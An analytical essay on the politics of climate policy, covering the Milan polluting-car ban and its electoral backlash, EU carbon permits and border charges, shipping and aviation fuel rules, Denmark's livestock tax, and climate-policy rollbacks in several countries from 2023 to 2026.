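In the same survey, the researchers randomly chose some people to read about the harms of meat and the benefits of substitutes. This raised support for policies to reduce meat consumption in both countries, whereas Harris's articles had made Americans less opposed to animal farming. The messages differed, and the information about harm may have caused the increase. In the American sample, the information initially seemed to raise support more among people who ate substitutes more often, but this difference did not persist after the researchers controlled for other characteristics.

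In a 2021 survey of 1,663 Germans, willingness to adopt an electric car or give up driving was one of the best predictors of accepting an end to combustion-engine cars. Appealing electric cars may make people accept the phase-out, or people who accept the phase-out may be more open to electric cars. Researchers could use a lottery to separate these explanations. For example, if a government offered large discounts on heat pumps to randomly chosen households, researchers could compare the winners' and losers' views on a boiler ban a few years later.

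### The Milan car ban

In Milan, an engine rule determined who lost money from a ban on polluting cars, which largely avoids the problem of people choosing their own group. The centre-left mayor, Giuseppe Sala, announced the ban, known as Area B, in July 2018 to clean up the city's air, not to cut carbon emissions. It applied to the most polluting cars on weekdays from 7:30 a.m. to 7:30 p.m., in an area where 97% of the city's residents live. The populist right-wing party Lega campaigned against it as an attack on poorer people.

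*The Political Consequences of Green Policies* (Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues, 2024) used a January 2021 survey of 1,073 Milanese car owners to study how the ban affected votes in the May 2019 European Parliament election. European emission standards sort cars into numbered classes, with higher numbers for newer, cleaner cars. The ban covered Euro 4 diesel cars but not Euro 4 petrol cars or any Euro 5 car, so the researchers could compare owners of fairly similar vehicles.

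Diesel owners may differ politically from petrol owners, for example because they drive more. The researchers therefore used difference-in-differences, as Dugoua did with patents, and calculated

effect = (D₄ − P₄) − (D₅ − P₅)

where D and P are the shares of diesel and petrol owners who voted for Lega, and the number is the Euro class. The second bracket measures the usual difference between diesel and petrol owners, since the ban affected neither group of Euro 5 owners. The method assumes that this difference is the same for both classes. The researchers also allowed for age, sex, education and income.

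Owning a banned car raised the probability of voting for Lega by an average of 13.5 percentage points across six estimates, which range from 9 to 18 points. Lega's support in the whole sample was 24.4%. The preferred estimate is 18 points, but its confidence interval runs from about 3 to 34, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The researchers found no similar shift before the ban, and no shift among owners of slightly older diesels that were still legal.

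Affected owners reported a median loss of €3,750, about 17% of a typical resident's annual pre-tax income. Most of that loss was still to come when they voted, because the ban did not cover Euro 4 diesels until October 2019. Expecting the loss was apparently enough to influence their votes.

The ban did not turn these drivers against environmental protection. They were as likely as other drivers to support climate neutrality by 2050, and more likely to express interest in donating to a local clean-air group. But they were 36 percentage points more likely to say that governments and big companies should be more responsible than citizens for protecting the environment. Few of Lega's new voters came from the mayor's party, and about half had previously voted for small parties. The study doesn't show that the mayor lost votes overall because of the ban, since residents who liked cleaner air may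 have become more likely to vote for him.

Milan also offered compensation. In 2019 only people on low incomes could apply, and the average payment was €2,328. In 2020 the city removed the income limit and the average rose to €3,557, close to the median loss. Owners who received money were no more likely to switch to Lega than owners whose cars remained legal.

The evidence that compensation prevented the backlash is much weaker than the evidence for the backlash itself. The survey did not record when people received the money, and nobody could apply to the second scheme until a year after the election. Some owners may have expected the city to extend its offer, but others had no reason to count on it. People also had to apply, and those who trusted the city government may have been more willing to apply and less willing to vote for Lega.

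Votes are generally better evidence than stated support, because a survey respondent can approve of a ban without paying for it or weighing it against other issues. The Milan study falls between the two because it concerns a real policy and a real election but relies on people's memory of how they voted.

### Local losses and the cost of replacement

Clean technology can itself create losers. Colantone and colleagues describe a 2016 study by the political scientist Leah Stokes, who examined how wind farms affected elections in Ontario, Canada. The governing party's vote share fell by 4–10% in voting districts with a proposed or working turbine, compared with similar districts without one. The effect reached about 3 kilometres from the turbines. Nearby residents objected to the turbines' noise and appearance, so cheaper wind power would not have satisfied them and might have led to more turbines.

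Whole regions can resist emission restrictions because of the jobs at stake. Members of the US Congress whose districts depend heavily on carbon-intensive industry are less likely to vote for environmental laws, according to research that Colantone and colleagues cite. Local gains from clean energy may also produce support, but new factories and jobs did not stop Congress from cutting clean-energy subsidies in 2025.

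The drivers in Milan who moved to Lega had a legal substitute, because any petrol car built since 1993 could still enter the zone in 2019. They were hurt because the cars they already owned had lost much of their value.

Suppose new electric and petrol cars both cost €25,000. A driver about to buy a new car would lose little from a ban on selling petrol cars. A ban on driving diesels would cost someone far more if their diesel would have lasted another five years, because they would have to pay €25,000 for a replacement now and their old car might be almost worthless. If electric cars became €5,000 cheaper, this driver would still have to pay €20,000. Governments face the same difficulty with coal plants.

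Falling prices should therefore make it easier to ban sales of new petrol cars than to ban the cars people already drive. A government can reduce owners' losses from the second kind of ban by giving them time to wear out their cars or by paying them to buy replacements.

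## Sectors without cheap substitutes as a comparison group

A Milan driver who had to replace an old diesel could buy another car at an ordinary price. In steel, cement, shipping, aviation and livestock farming, the usual examples of hard-to-abate sectors, clean substitutes are still unproven or cost far more than the dirty product, even for a buyer who needs new equipment anyway. If cheap substitutes are what make restrictions politically feasible, we would expect governments to restrict these sectors less strictly than electricity and cars.

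The EU has some of the strictest rules for these sectors, so the table mostly lists European limits. The aviation prices come from the *ReFuelEU Aviation Annual Technical Report 2025* (2025) by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. Clean steel, cement and ship fuel have small and varied markets, so those entries are rough calculations or describe where the extra cost comes from.

| Sector | Extra cost of the clean product | Strictest limit in force |
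|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Usually none for new plants | Bans on coal power |
| Steel | Over $200 per tonne of iron for hydrogen, minus the coal saved | EU carbon price, with most permits free |
| Cement | About €90 per tonne if carbon capture and storage costs €150 per tonne of CO₂ | EU carbon price, with most permits free |
| Shipping | Varies by fuel; biofuels supplied 1.2% of reported fuel in 2025 | EU carbon price and limit on the emissions intensity of fuel |
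| Aviation | €1,351 per tonne of fuel, or 184% (2024) | 2% clean fuel quota at EU airports |
| Livestock | No method removes all of a herd's emissions | No carbon price yet; Denmark plans one from 2030 |

For steel, the calculation assumes that hydrogen replaces coal in turning ore into iron, which takes at least 54 kilograms of hydrogen per tonne. *Emerging clean technologies* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2024) puts the equipment and other fixed costs of clean hydrogen at about $2 or more per kilogram outside China. Electricity at the 2025 average solar price adds roughly another $2. Cement is harder to clean up because much of its carbon dioxide comes from limestone rather than fuel, so plants have to capture about 0.6 tonnes of the gas per tonne of cement. The €150 in the table is only an illustration.

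As the claim predicts, none of the five sectors faces a limit as strict as a ban on coal power. But the EU has adopted rules that get much stricter over time for all of them except livestock, and Denmark plans to tax the emissions of cattle and pigs.

### Free permits and the border charge

In the EU's carbon market, power companies generally have to buy their permits, while heavy industry gets most of its permits free. Dwyer (2026), in *What the EU's carbon market review means for climate action*, reports that companies receive 43% of all permits free.

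The number of free permits a factory gets depends on a benchmark based on the cleanest 10% of producers in its sector. Factories that emit more than the benchmark have to buy permits for the excess. Under the benchmarks proposed in 2026, free permits would cover about 75% of industry's emissions, according to EcoPolitic's *The European Commission has presented new benchmarks for CO₂ emissions*.

Suppose a steelworks emits 1 million tonnes a year and gets 750,000 free permits. OPIS's *EU ETS Proposal Softens Carbon Cap Cuts* gives a permit price of €79.51 for July 2026. Rounding that to €80, the steelworks pays €20 million instead of €80 million. It still saves €80 for every tonne it cuts, because it needs one permit fewer, and the cap on total emissions stays the same. Free permits therefore make the restriction much cheaper for the owners without necessarily making it less strict. They do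 weaken it in one way, because steel prices rise less and buyers have less reason to cut back on steel.

Industry has continued to win concessions of this kind. In November 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to give energy-intensive companies about 121 million more free permits between 2026 and 2030. The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances* (2026) explains that industry and national governments had complained when new benchmarks reduced the free allocation. The extra permits are worth more than €10 billion, according to EUbusiness' *EU institutions agree new rules for free carbon allowances* (2026).

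The EU decided to phase out free permits for steel, cement and several other products even though their clean substitutes were expensive. It could do so because it was also introducing a border carbon charge, which makes importers pay for the emissions from making their goods. The charge began in 2026 and rises as the number of free permits falls.

To see how this changes the politics, suppose each tonne of steel causes 2 tonnes of emissions and the carbon price is €80. With 75% of its permits free, a European producer pays €40 per tonne of steel, while a foreign competitor with no carbon price pays nothing. Once the free permits are gone and the border charge applies in full, both pay €160. The European producer's costs rise by €120, but it is no longer at a disadvantage in its home market. Its customers pay most of the €120, which is about 0.5% of the price of a €25,000 car that contains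 a tonne of steel.

The charge doesn't help European producers sell abroad, and it puts European manufacturers that use steel at a disadvantage. A foreign competitor can buy steel without paying for its emissions, make it into machine parts and export them to Europe. On 1 December 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to extend the charge to 417 such products from 2028. This would raise the value of the imports the charge covers from €111 billion a year to €265 billion, according to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). The deal also allows temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances", as Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) reports.

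Most of the withdrawal of free permits is still to come, and the European Commission already wants to delay it. Under existing law, the covered sectors lose their last free permits in 2034. In July 2026 the Commission proposed moving that date to 2038 and giving back 15% of the withdrawn permits from 2028. In return, companies would have to do more to cut emissions. According to ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026), from 2031 they would get 80% of their free permits only after submitting a verified investment plan, and the other 20% only after showing that their emissions had fallen.

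The Commission also wants to use 400 million permits to pay for clean industrial technology from 2028. The carbon market would then fund innovation policy for the sectors that have the most difficulty with the carbon price. Governments and Parliament still have to agree on the plan, and a leaked compromise in November contained further protection for industry, according to Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026). As with methyl bromide, expensive substitutes did not stop governments from setting an end date, but they have made that date harder to keep.

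### The postponed limit on ship fuel

Shipping produces about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2023 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, set a goal of net-zero emissions by or around 2050. In April 2025 its members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework to put that goal into practice, by 63 votes to 16, according to Bureau Veritas' *MARINE ENVIRONMENT PROTECTION COMMITTEE 83rd SESSION (MEPC 83) Summary Report* (2025).

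The framework combined a fuel standard with a carbon price. It set an easier and a stricter target for the emissions intensity of a ship's fuel, and both tightened between 2028 and 2035. Ships that missed a target would have to pay into a fund, which would help developing countries and reward the use of clean fuels. Ship & Bunker's *Net-Zero Framework Faces Risk of Being Watered Down* (2026) reports a charge of $380 per tonne of carbon dioxide for missing the easier target.

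The charge of $380 per tonne of carbon dioxide is high, but ships would pay it only on emissions above the target. A ship whose emissions were 10% too high would pay roughly $110 per tonne of fuel. Burning a tonne of fuel oil emits about 3.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a charge on all emissions would come to nearly $1,200 per tonne of fuel. The fuel itself cost about $670 a tonne in Rotterdam in early December 2026.

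Members were due to adopt the framework in October 2025, but after a campaign by the United States they voted for a Saudi proposal to adjourn the meeting for a year. In its account of the meeting, *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), the shipowners' association BIMCO notes that the required fuels were not readily available and would probably be very expensive. This fits the claim that costly substitutes make limits hard to adopt.

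Members also disagreed about how the rule should take effect. IMO amendments normally enter into force after a set period of at least 16 months, unless enough countries object. Some countries wanted to require each government to accept this one explicitly, which could have delayed it indefinitely. The usual procedure partly solves the free-rider problem in Barrett's models, because a country that does nothing is still bound.

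Negotiators tried to rebuild support in 2026. Nearly 100 delegations spoke about the framework at a spring meeting, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026). Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026) reports that the framework remained largely intact after another round in September. In late November, most of the countries that spoke still supported the original design. But on 4 December the IMO ended its talks without a vote on adoption. Members agreed only on an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate from April 2027.

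The outline is weaker and would take effect later. It starts with one target instead of two and leaves the size of the cuts undecided. It also lets shipping companies invest in clean projects instead of paying into the fund. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) points out that these investments could earn a return, so companies might profit from missing their targets. The rules would enter into force in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

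The cost of clean fuel is only part of the explanation. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers led the opposition, while many of the companies that would have to buy the fuel wanted a deal. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, said it was disappointed. It wants one global rule to replace regional carbon prices, so that ships do not pay twice for the same emissions. DuPont had similar reasons for preferring a treaty on CFCs to American rules alone.

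Cheaper clean fuel would reduce the cost to shipowners, but it would not remove an oil exporter's objection, because it would threaten oil sales even more. Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that the United States also proposed a voluntary reward scheme. This would replace a restriction with innovation policy, making the two competing options.

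### Rising quotas for aviation fuel

The EU's quota for clean aviation fuel is the clearest evidence that governments don't always wait for cheap substitutes. Clean aviation fuel cost almost three times as much as ordinary jet fuel in 2024, yet the EU requires suppliers to blend it into the fuel they sell at airports that handle about 95% of EU air traffic. The required share started at 2% in 2025 and rises to 70% in 2050, according to Climate Catalyst's *Sustainable aviation fuel policy in the EU*.

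The quota was acceptable largely because it starts low. If clean fuel costs €2,085 a tonne and ordinary fuel €734, a 2% quota adds only €27 to the cost of a tonne of blended fuel. The table repeats this calculation for later years, assuming prices stay at their 2024 levels and fuel makes up a quarter of an airline's costs.

| Year | Clean fuel quota | Extra cost of blended fuel | Extra cost of a flight |
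|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| 2030 | 6% | 11% | 3% |
| 2035 | 20% | 37% | 9% |
| 2050 | 70% | 129% | 32% |

The 2% clean-fuel quota for aviation would add about €2 to a €200 ticket. The price of a substitute is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a restriction, which also depends on how much of the substitute the law requires. Replacing CFCs likewise added little to the price of a refrigerator, because refrigerant was such a small part of it. But the aviation quota rises over time, and by 2050 it would add about €64 to the same ticket unless clean fuel gets cheaper.

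The quota also applies to every airline that refuels at a European airport, so a European carrier is at no disadvantage to an American one on the same route. A companion rule stops airlines from avoiding the expensive fuel by filling up elsewhere. Airlines with European hubs still face a cost that competitors based in Istanbul or Dubai do not.

Suppliers probably beat the EU's 2% target for green jet fuel in 2025. An EU official told reporters there had been "a clear supply response to the mandate" (The Star, *European airlines likely beat 2% green jet fuel target*, 2026). This is some evidence of reverse causation, with restrictions leading to clean technology, because the quota came before the supply. However, the fuel is still expensive.

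The law's requirement for synthetic fuel, which companies make from hydrogen and captured carbon dioxide, is harder to meet. Synthetic fuel must make up 1.2% of aviation fuel from 2030 and 5% from 2035. When EASA published its report, no company had made a final decision to build a commercial plant in the EU. Atouife and Jenkins expect synthetic fuel to remain considerably more expensive than fossil fuel in 2030, even after current policies make its ingredients cheaper.

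Continuing to burn fossil fuel and removing the carbon dioxide from the air afterwards isn't cheap either. Atouife and Jenkins project that removal will cost $346–427 per tonne by 2030, several times the EU carbon price. They conclude that clean hydrogen will still need subsidies, a carbon price or regulation after its cost falls. Innovation therefore lowers the cost of limiting emissions from these fuels, but a limit is still needed.

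Airlines asked the EU to delay parts of the law in March 2026, after war in the Middle East raised fuel prices. The EU's transport commissioner refused, according to Khaleej Times' *European airlines, EU spar over calls to delay green-fuel rules* (2026). The Commission will evaluate the quotas in 2027 but does not plan to rewrite them, as S&P Global's *EU to stick to SAF mandates, resists industry calls for change* (2026) reports.

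But the Commission also said that it "will not fine fuel suppliers" that miss the synthetic fuel quota, according to E&E News' *EU backs off penalties for failing to supply green aviation fuel*. National governments are responsible for the fines, so the law still applies. But a company deciding whether to build an expensive plant may now doubt that its customers will have to buy the fuel. High costs can weaken a restriction by making enforcement lax, even if the legal limit stays the same.

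### Farming and the Danish livestock tax

Governments have been much more reluctant to restrict emissions from livestock. The EU's carbon market does not cover farming, as Delépine notes, although it covers fertiliser factories. Cattle produce methane as they digest food, and manure releases more. Feed additives and better manure storage can reduce these emissions but not eliminate them, so a large cut usually means keeping fewer animals.

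Farm emissions are also difficult to tax because they are hard to measure. A fertiliser plant has a few chimneys, while a country may have tens of thousands of farms whose emissions vary with breed, feed and weather. Cheap plant-based meat would not make measurement easier.

Denmark plans to tax livestock emissions anyway. In June 2024 its government reached an agreement with the main farmers' association, a conservation group, trade unions and industry, and a broad majority in parliament backed the plan that November. The tax is due to start in 2030 at 300 kroner (about €40) per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent and rise to 750 kroner (about €100) in 2035.

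Farmers will pay much less than that on average, because the tax exempts an amount equal to 60% of average emissions for each type of animal. If the average cow emits 5 tonnes a year, the first 3 tonnes are exempt, and in 2030 a farmer pays 600 kroner for that cow instead of 1,500. Cutting the cow's emissions by a tonne still lowers the bill by the full 300 kroner. Much like free permits for steelworks, the exemption reduces farmers' total bill while keeping most of their incentive to cut emissions.

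Other parts of the agreement made it easier for farmers to accept. They got more than five years' notice, and the government promised to return the early revenue to the industry to help pay for cleaner production. The government also set aside about 40 billion kroner, mainly to turn farmland into forest and other natural areas, which means many farmers will be paid for land they give up.

Denmark exports much of its pork and dairy produce, and no border charge protects its farmers, so neither cheap substitutes nor protection from foreign competition easily explains its decision to tax farm emissions. A more likely reason is the country's legal target of a 70% cut in emissions by 2030. As wind power replaced coal, farming made up a larger share of the remaining emissions, and the target became harder to meet without cutting them. If so, cheap technology in one sector can increase the pressure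 to restrict another. But the tax is closer to a pledge than to a restriction in force until farmers start to pay it.

### Trade, organisation and other differences

The five sectors differ from electricity in more than the cost of their substitutes. Steelmakers compete internationally, while most countries generate most of their own electricity, so governments have more reason to fear leakage when they raise the cost of steel.

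The EU's rules suggest that trade matters a great deal. The EU gives free permits to industries at risk of leakage, whether or not they have a cheap way to cut emissions. Its criteria for adding products to the border charge don't consider the price of clean substitutes either. Carbon costs have to make up at least 5% of a product's total cost, imports have to make up at least 10% of its EU market, and its production has to cause at least 150,000 tonnes of emissions.

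The best comparison would be a sector with expensive substitutes but little foreign competition. Waste incineration comes close, because cities burn most of their rubbish locally and incinerators need costly equipment to capture carbon dioxide. The Commission has proposed bringing incinerators into the carbon market in 2031. They would need permits for 25% of their emissions at first and 100% by 2034, although plants that heat homes could get some permits free. The Commission was therefore willing to propose a fairly quick transition to a full carbon price in a sector without much foreign competition. But this is still a proposal, and one sector isn't enough evidence to settle the question.

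Aviation also suggests that trade exposure can matter more than the price of the substitute. The EU adopted fuel quotas that apply to all airlines at its airports. It has been more cautious about charging for emissions on long flights, because other governments see such charges as interference. The Commission's July 2026 proposal would extend the carbon price from 2029 to flights that land within 5,000 kilometres of central Europe. This would exclude flights to China and the United States, which both oppose a wider charge.

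The number of companies has a less predictable effect. A few large steelmakers can organise more easily than thousands of small firms, which should help them resist limits. Farmers are far more numerous, yet they have won even broader exemptions, probably because they have strong associations and many voters in rural districts. Like the steelmakers, DuPont and its competitors were few and well organised, but they used their influence to support limits once they expected to profit from the limits.

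No published study appears to separate the effect of substitute costs on a sector's emission restrictions from the effects of trade exposure and political organisation. The research on corporate net-zero pledges compared many sectors, but it measured voluntary promises rather than legal limits. There are only five hard-to-abate sectors, and they differ in so many ways that almost any explanation can fit the pattern.

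A stronger test would compare the same sector across countries where its substitute became cheap at different times. Steel may eventually allow such a comparison, because hydrogen should become affordable first where clean electricity is cheap, while producers everywhere compete in much the same world market. Too few steelworks run on hydrogen to do this now.

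## Climate policy rollbacks from 2023 to 2026

If cheap clean technology makes emission restrictions easier to adopt, it should also make them easier to keep. The years after 2022 are a good test because clean technology spread quickly while several governments rolled back climate policies. The world's solar capacity more than doubled between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. Sales of electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, rose from about 10 million in 2022 to around 20 million in 2025, and annual installations of grid batteries roughly quadrupled between 2022 and 2024. Growth in electric car sales slowed, though, and *State of Climate Action 2025*, a progress report that IEF republished in part, no longer classifies these sales as on track for 2030.

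### What governments and companies reversed

In 2023 German chancellor Olaf Scholz's coalition passed a law requiring new heating systems to use at least 65% renewable energy, which usually meant a heat pump. The law took effect in 2024, but for most existing homes the requirement would apply only once their town had finished a local heating plan, due by about mid-2026 in large cities. Many Germans thought the law costly and overly bureaucratic, according to an AFP report on Terra Daily, and the next chancellor, Friedrich Merz, promised to abolish it. On 10 July 2026 the Bundestag voted 323 to 271 to replace it (Carrilho, 2026).

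German homeowners can now keep installing gas and oil boilers. But the share of biogas and other climate-neutral fuels must rise from 10% in 2029 to at least 60% by 2040, and all heating must be climate-neutral by 2045 (Clean Energy Wire, *Germany adopts new heating energy rules amid widespread criticism*). Argus Media's *Germany mulls 2045 climate neutrality in building law* (2026) describes a government amendment that would make fuel suppliers responsible for the switch. The reform therefore shifts costs from boiler replacement to later heating bills. Julia Bläsius of the think tank Agora Energiewende warned that a shortage of green gas could make those bills high, especially for tenants.

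Canada abolished its consumer carbon charge. The charge had reached C$80 per tonne, or about 18 cents on a litre of petrol, and the government returned most of the money through regular rebates. In October 2023 the government exempted home heating oil for three years. Mark Carney then set the charge to zero from 1 April 2025, shortly after he became prime minister and just before an election. He kept the separate carbon price for industry.

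In September 2023, Rishi Sunak's government in Britain postponed the ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035. The Labour government that followed restored the 2030 date but allowed sales of new hybrids until 2035. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. Her party is in opposition, so the Act and its net-zero target remain law.

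The United States cut both clean-energy subsidies and emission limits. A tax law of July 2025 ended many of the subsidies early. In February 2026 the EPA withdrew its endangerment finding, a 2009 decision that greenhouse gases from vehicles threaten public health and welfare. The finding was the legal basis for federal limits on those gases, and EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) announced the end of all such limits for cars and trucks. The repeal took effect on 20 April, according to J. J. Keller's *EPA reverses Endangerment Finding, scraps GHG emission standards for vehicles* (2026). Opponents sued, but by mid-August the court had not set a timetable for the main arguments, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), which supports the repeal and criticizes the delay.

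Companies also retreated from climate commitments. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members promised to align their lending with net zero by 2050. Several big Canadian and European banks followed, and the remaining members voted to close the alliance in October 2025. A similar alliance of insurers had already shut down, and one for asset managers suspended its work after BlackRock left. Shell weakened a target for the carbon intensity of its products in 2024, and in 2025 BP cut its planned spending on clean energy and raised spending on oil and gas.

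### The European car rule

In 2023 the EU agreed that new cars sold from 2035 must emit no carbon dioxide, which effectively banned petrol and diesel models. In 2025 the European Parliament voted by 458 to 101 to let carmakers meet their 2025–2027 targets on average over the three years instead of every year, according to the European Parliament's *CO2 emissions*.

That December the European Commission proposed lowering the 2035 target from a 100% cut to 90%. Carmakers would have to offset the remaining 10% with low-carbon steel made in the EU, synthetic fuels or biofuels, according to the European Parliament's *CO2 emission performance standards for new light duty vehicles and vehicle labelling*. Governments then argued for months until France and Germany made a deal. Amelang (2026), in *France and Germany strike deal to further weaken EU combustion engine phaseout*, cites German press reports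 that France would accept an 80% target without offsets in return for Germany's support for "Buy European" rules for public subsidies and contracts.

On 4 November 2026 the Parliament's environment committee voted for a target of 87.5%, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026). Euronews' *MEPs back further weakening of 2035 car emissions targets* (2026) called this a striking U-turn. In December Euronews' *EU moves to water down car emissions rules after Franco-German push* (2026) reported plans to drop the offsets.

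The campaign group Transport & Environment estimates that about 85% of new cars would still be battery-electric under a 90% target. The other 15% would then emit, on average, two-thirds as much as a typical new car in 2021. The table applies that ratio to the other proposals.

| Version of the 2035 rule | Required cut from 2021 | New cars that could still burn fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Law agreed in 2023 | 100% | None |
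| Commission proposal | 90%, plus offsets | 15% |
| Parliament committee | 87.5% | 19% |
| France and Germany | 80% | 30% |

The real shares could be higher, because the committee also wants to count small European electric cars as more than one vehicle and to treat cars that run only on approved fuels as zero-emission. Most new cars would still be electric under all the proposals. Transport & Environment expects the Commission's version to raise total car emissions between 2025 and 2050 by about 10%.

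Germany argued that its carmakers needed more time because of Chinese competition and American tariffs. DuPont was in the opposite position when it supported limits on CFCs, because it expected to profit from the replacements. European carmakers have a replacement for petrol cars, but Chinese companies make it more cheaply, so the Europeans could lose customers under a rule that speeds up the switch. Cheap clean technology can therefore increase opposition to a restriction when foreign companies sell the technology. Transport & Environment disagrees that a weaker rule would help the industry. Its *Position paper on the revision of the EU car CO2 standards* (2026) warns that weakening the rule sends a confusing signal just when European firms need to catch up.

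### Which restrictions survived

Governments adopted or tightened other limits in the same years. China extended its national carbon market from electricity to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. In 2024 Brazil passed a law to create a carbon market, and Turkey did the same in 2025. Ethiopia banned imports of petrol and diesel cars in 2024, mainly to save foreign currency spent on fuel. Ethiopia had cheap hydropower and could import cheap Chinese electric cars, so the ban is one of the better examples of a substitute making a restriction possible.

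The European Parliament's *EU climate law* describes a law that sets a binding target to cut net emissions by 90% by 2040, compared with 1990, but delays ETS2, a new carbon price on heating and road fuel, from 2027 to 2028. Foreign carbon credits can supply up to five percentage points of the cut. Parliament passed the law by 413 votes to 226. EU governments gave final approval on 5 March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council validates 2040 climate target* (2026).

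Poland welcomed the delay in a statement published by the Council of the EU. It said that countries like Poland were already cutting emissions from buildings and transport through national policies, and called ETS2 "an unnecessary instrument" for them. A government can make this argument more easily when clean technology is spreading anyway.

The table sorts the main reversals by the cost of the substitute and by how visible the policy's cost was to households.

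| Policy | Was the substitute cheap? | Did households see a cost? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German 65% heating rule | No, high purchase cost | Yes | Repealed, 2045 end date kept |
| Canadian consumer carbon charge | Partly | Yes, at the pump | Abolished, industrial price kept |
| EU carbon price on heating and road fuel | Partly | Yes, once it starts | Delayed by a year |
| EU 2035 car rule | Nearly | Not yet | Likely to weaken |
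| US vehicle standards | Partly | Only through car prices | Abolished, in court |
| US wind and solar credits | Yes | No, taxpayers paid | Ended early |
| Banks' net-zero alliance | Varied by borrower | No | Closed |

Visible household costs explain much of the German and Canadian reversals and the European delay. Canada kept the carbon price that industry pays, and the EU kept its original carbon market for power stations and factories. Canada and Germany also remain on the OECD's list of countries with a net-zero target in law. As in 2019, governments found it easier to commit to a distant national emissions target than to charge people for emissions from heating and driving.

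The American reversals and the banks' withdrawals don't fit this explanation. The wind and solar credits lowered the cost of clean power, and the alliance the banks left charged households nothing. Wind and solar farms were the cheapest substitutes on the list, but the policies that supported them were still rolled back.

Canada's experience also shows that compensation can fail if people don't notice it. The independent Parliamentary Budget Officer found that most households received more in rebates than they paid directly in carbon charges. But Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022), in *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing*, found that Canadians substantially underestimated their rebates. Telling them the true amounts did little to win over opponents and may have deepened the divide between parties. Drivers saw the charge whenever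 they filled up, while the rebate arrived as a separate bank deposit.

### Why Republican districts did not save the credits

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 came close to testing policy sequencing. It offered tax credits for clean power, factories and electric cars, and its supporters hoped that the companies and workers who benefited would defend it. By most counts, at least three-quarters of the announced investment was in Republican-held districts. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal the credits abruptly, and 21 signed a similar letter in March 2025.

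The House nevertheless passed the repeal by 218 votes to 214 on 3 July 2025, as part of President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The Senate had passed it 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie. Only two House Republicans voted against the final bill, and neither did so mainly because of clean energy. If two more had joined them, the vote would have been tied and the bill would have failed. The Republicans who had signed the letters therefore had enough votes to save the credits, but almost all of them voted for the bill.

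Republicans in Congress could not vote on the clean-energy credits separately from the rest of the bill. The bill also extended expiring tax cuts from 2017, and ending the credits saved roughly half a trillion dollars over ten years to help pay for them. A Republican who voted against the bill to protect a battery factory would have been voting for higher taxes on most constituents and opposing the president, who could support a rival in the next primary.

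The new jobs were also few compared with the number of voters. A House district has about 760,000 residents. If a factory employs 2,000 people and supports 6,000 more, including families and suppliers, about 1% of the district depends on it. Many of the factories had not opened by the time of the vote. In a 2023 poll by *The Washington Post* and the University of Maryland, about seven in ten Americans said they had heard little or nothing about the Inflation Reduction Act.

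Research published before the repeal gave reasons to doubt that the credits would build enough political support to survive. In *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), a study of clean-energy laws in four American states, the political scientist Leah Stokes found that fossil fuel companies and electric utilities often weakened the laws once they understood the effects, because young clean-energy industries were not yet strong enough to stop them. In *Uncertain Futures* (2023), Gazmararian and Tingley argued that people in fossil fuel regions distrust promises of green investment because a later government can break them. If so, the prospect of repeal reduces the support that is supposed to prevent it. Both books predate the 2025 vote, so they cannot show why particular members of Congress voted as they did.

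Clean-energy industries won some concessions. The House's first version gave most wind and solar projects only 60 days to start construction. The final law gave them a year, and projects that started later could qualify if they were running by the end of 2027. Senators also removed a proposed tax on wind and solar projects that used Chinese components. Credits for batteries, nuclear power and most clean-energy factories lasted longer. Buyers of electric cars, who had no comparable lobby, lost their $7,500 credit on 30 September 2025.

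This pattern supports a weaker version of the sequencing theory. Subsidies created companies that could delay and soften a repeal, but could not defeat one that their own party's leaders had made a priority. These companies fought to keep their credits, and there was no carbon price proposal for them to support. Withdrawing the subsidies could prove expensive later, since the United States needed a much higher carbon price in 2050 in the simulation where its subsidies stopped and started.

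The EPA repealed the vehicle standards for reasons that would still apply if electric cars were cheaper. It concluded that Congress never gave it the power to regulate vehicles to address climate change. It added that American vehicle rules cannot materially affect the world's climate, which is similar to the reasoning that keeps countries out of Barrett's treaties. The agency also estimates that the repeal will save $1.3 trillion in vehicle costs, so it treats cleaner cars as a large expense for buyers.

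### Texas

Texas shows how far cheap clean power can spread without emission restrictions. It has strong sun and wind, plenty of private land and a power market that lets new plants connect fairly quickly. By 2025 it had more large-scale solar capacity than California. Policy also helped. The state had organised about $7 billion of power lines to its windy western plains, and developers received federal tax credits.

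In 2023 the Texas legislature began to phase out the state's renewable energy requirement, which the market had exceeded many times over. Rather than limit fossil fuels, it created a fund to provide low-interest loans for new gas plants. Many legislators blamed wind and solar for making the grid less reliable, although failures at gas wells and gas plants had caused much of the February 2021 blackout.

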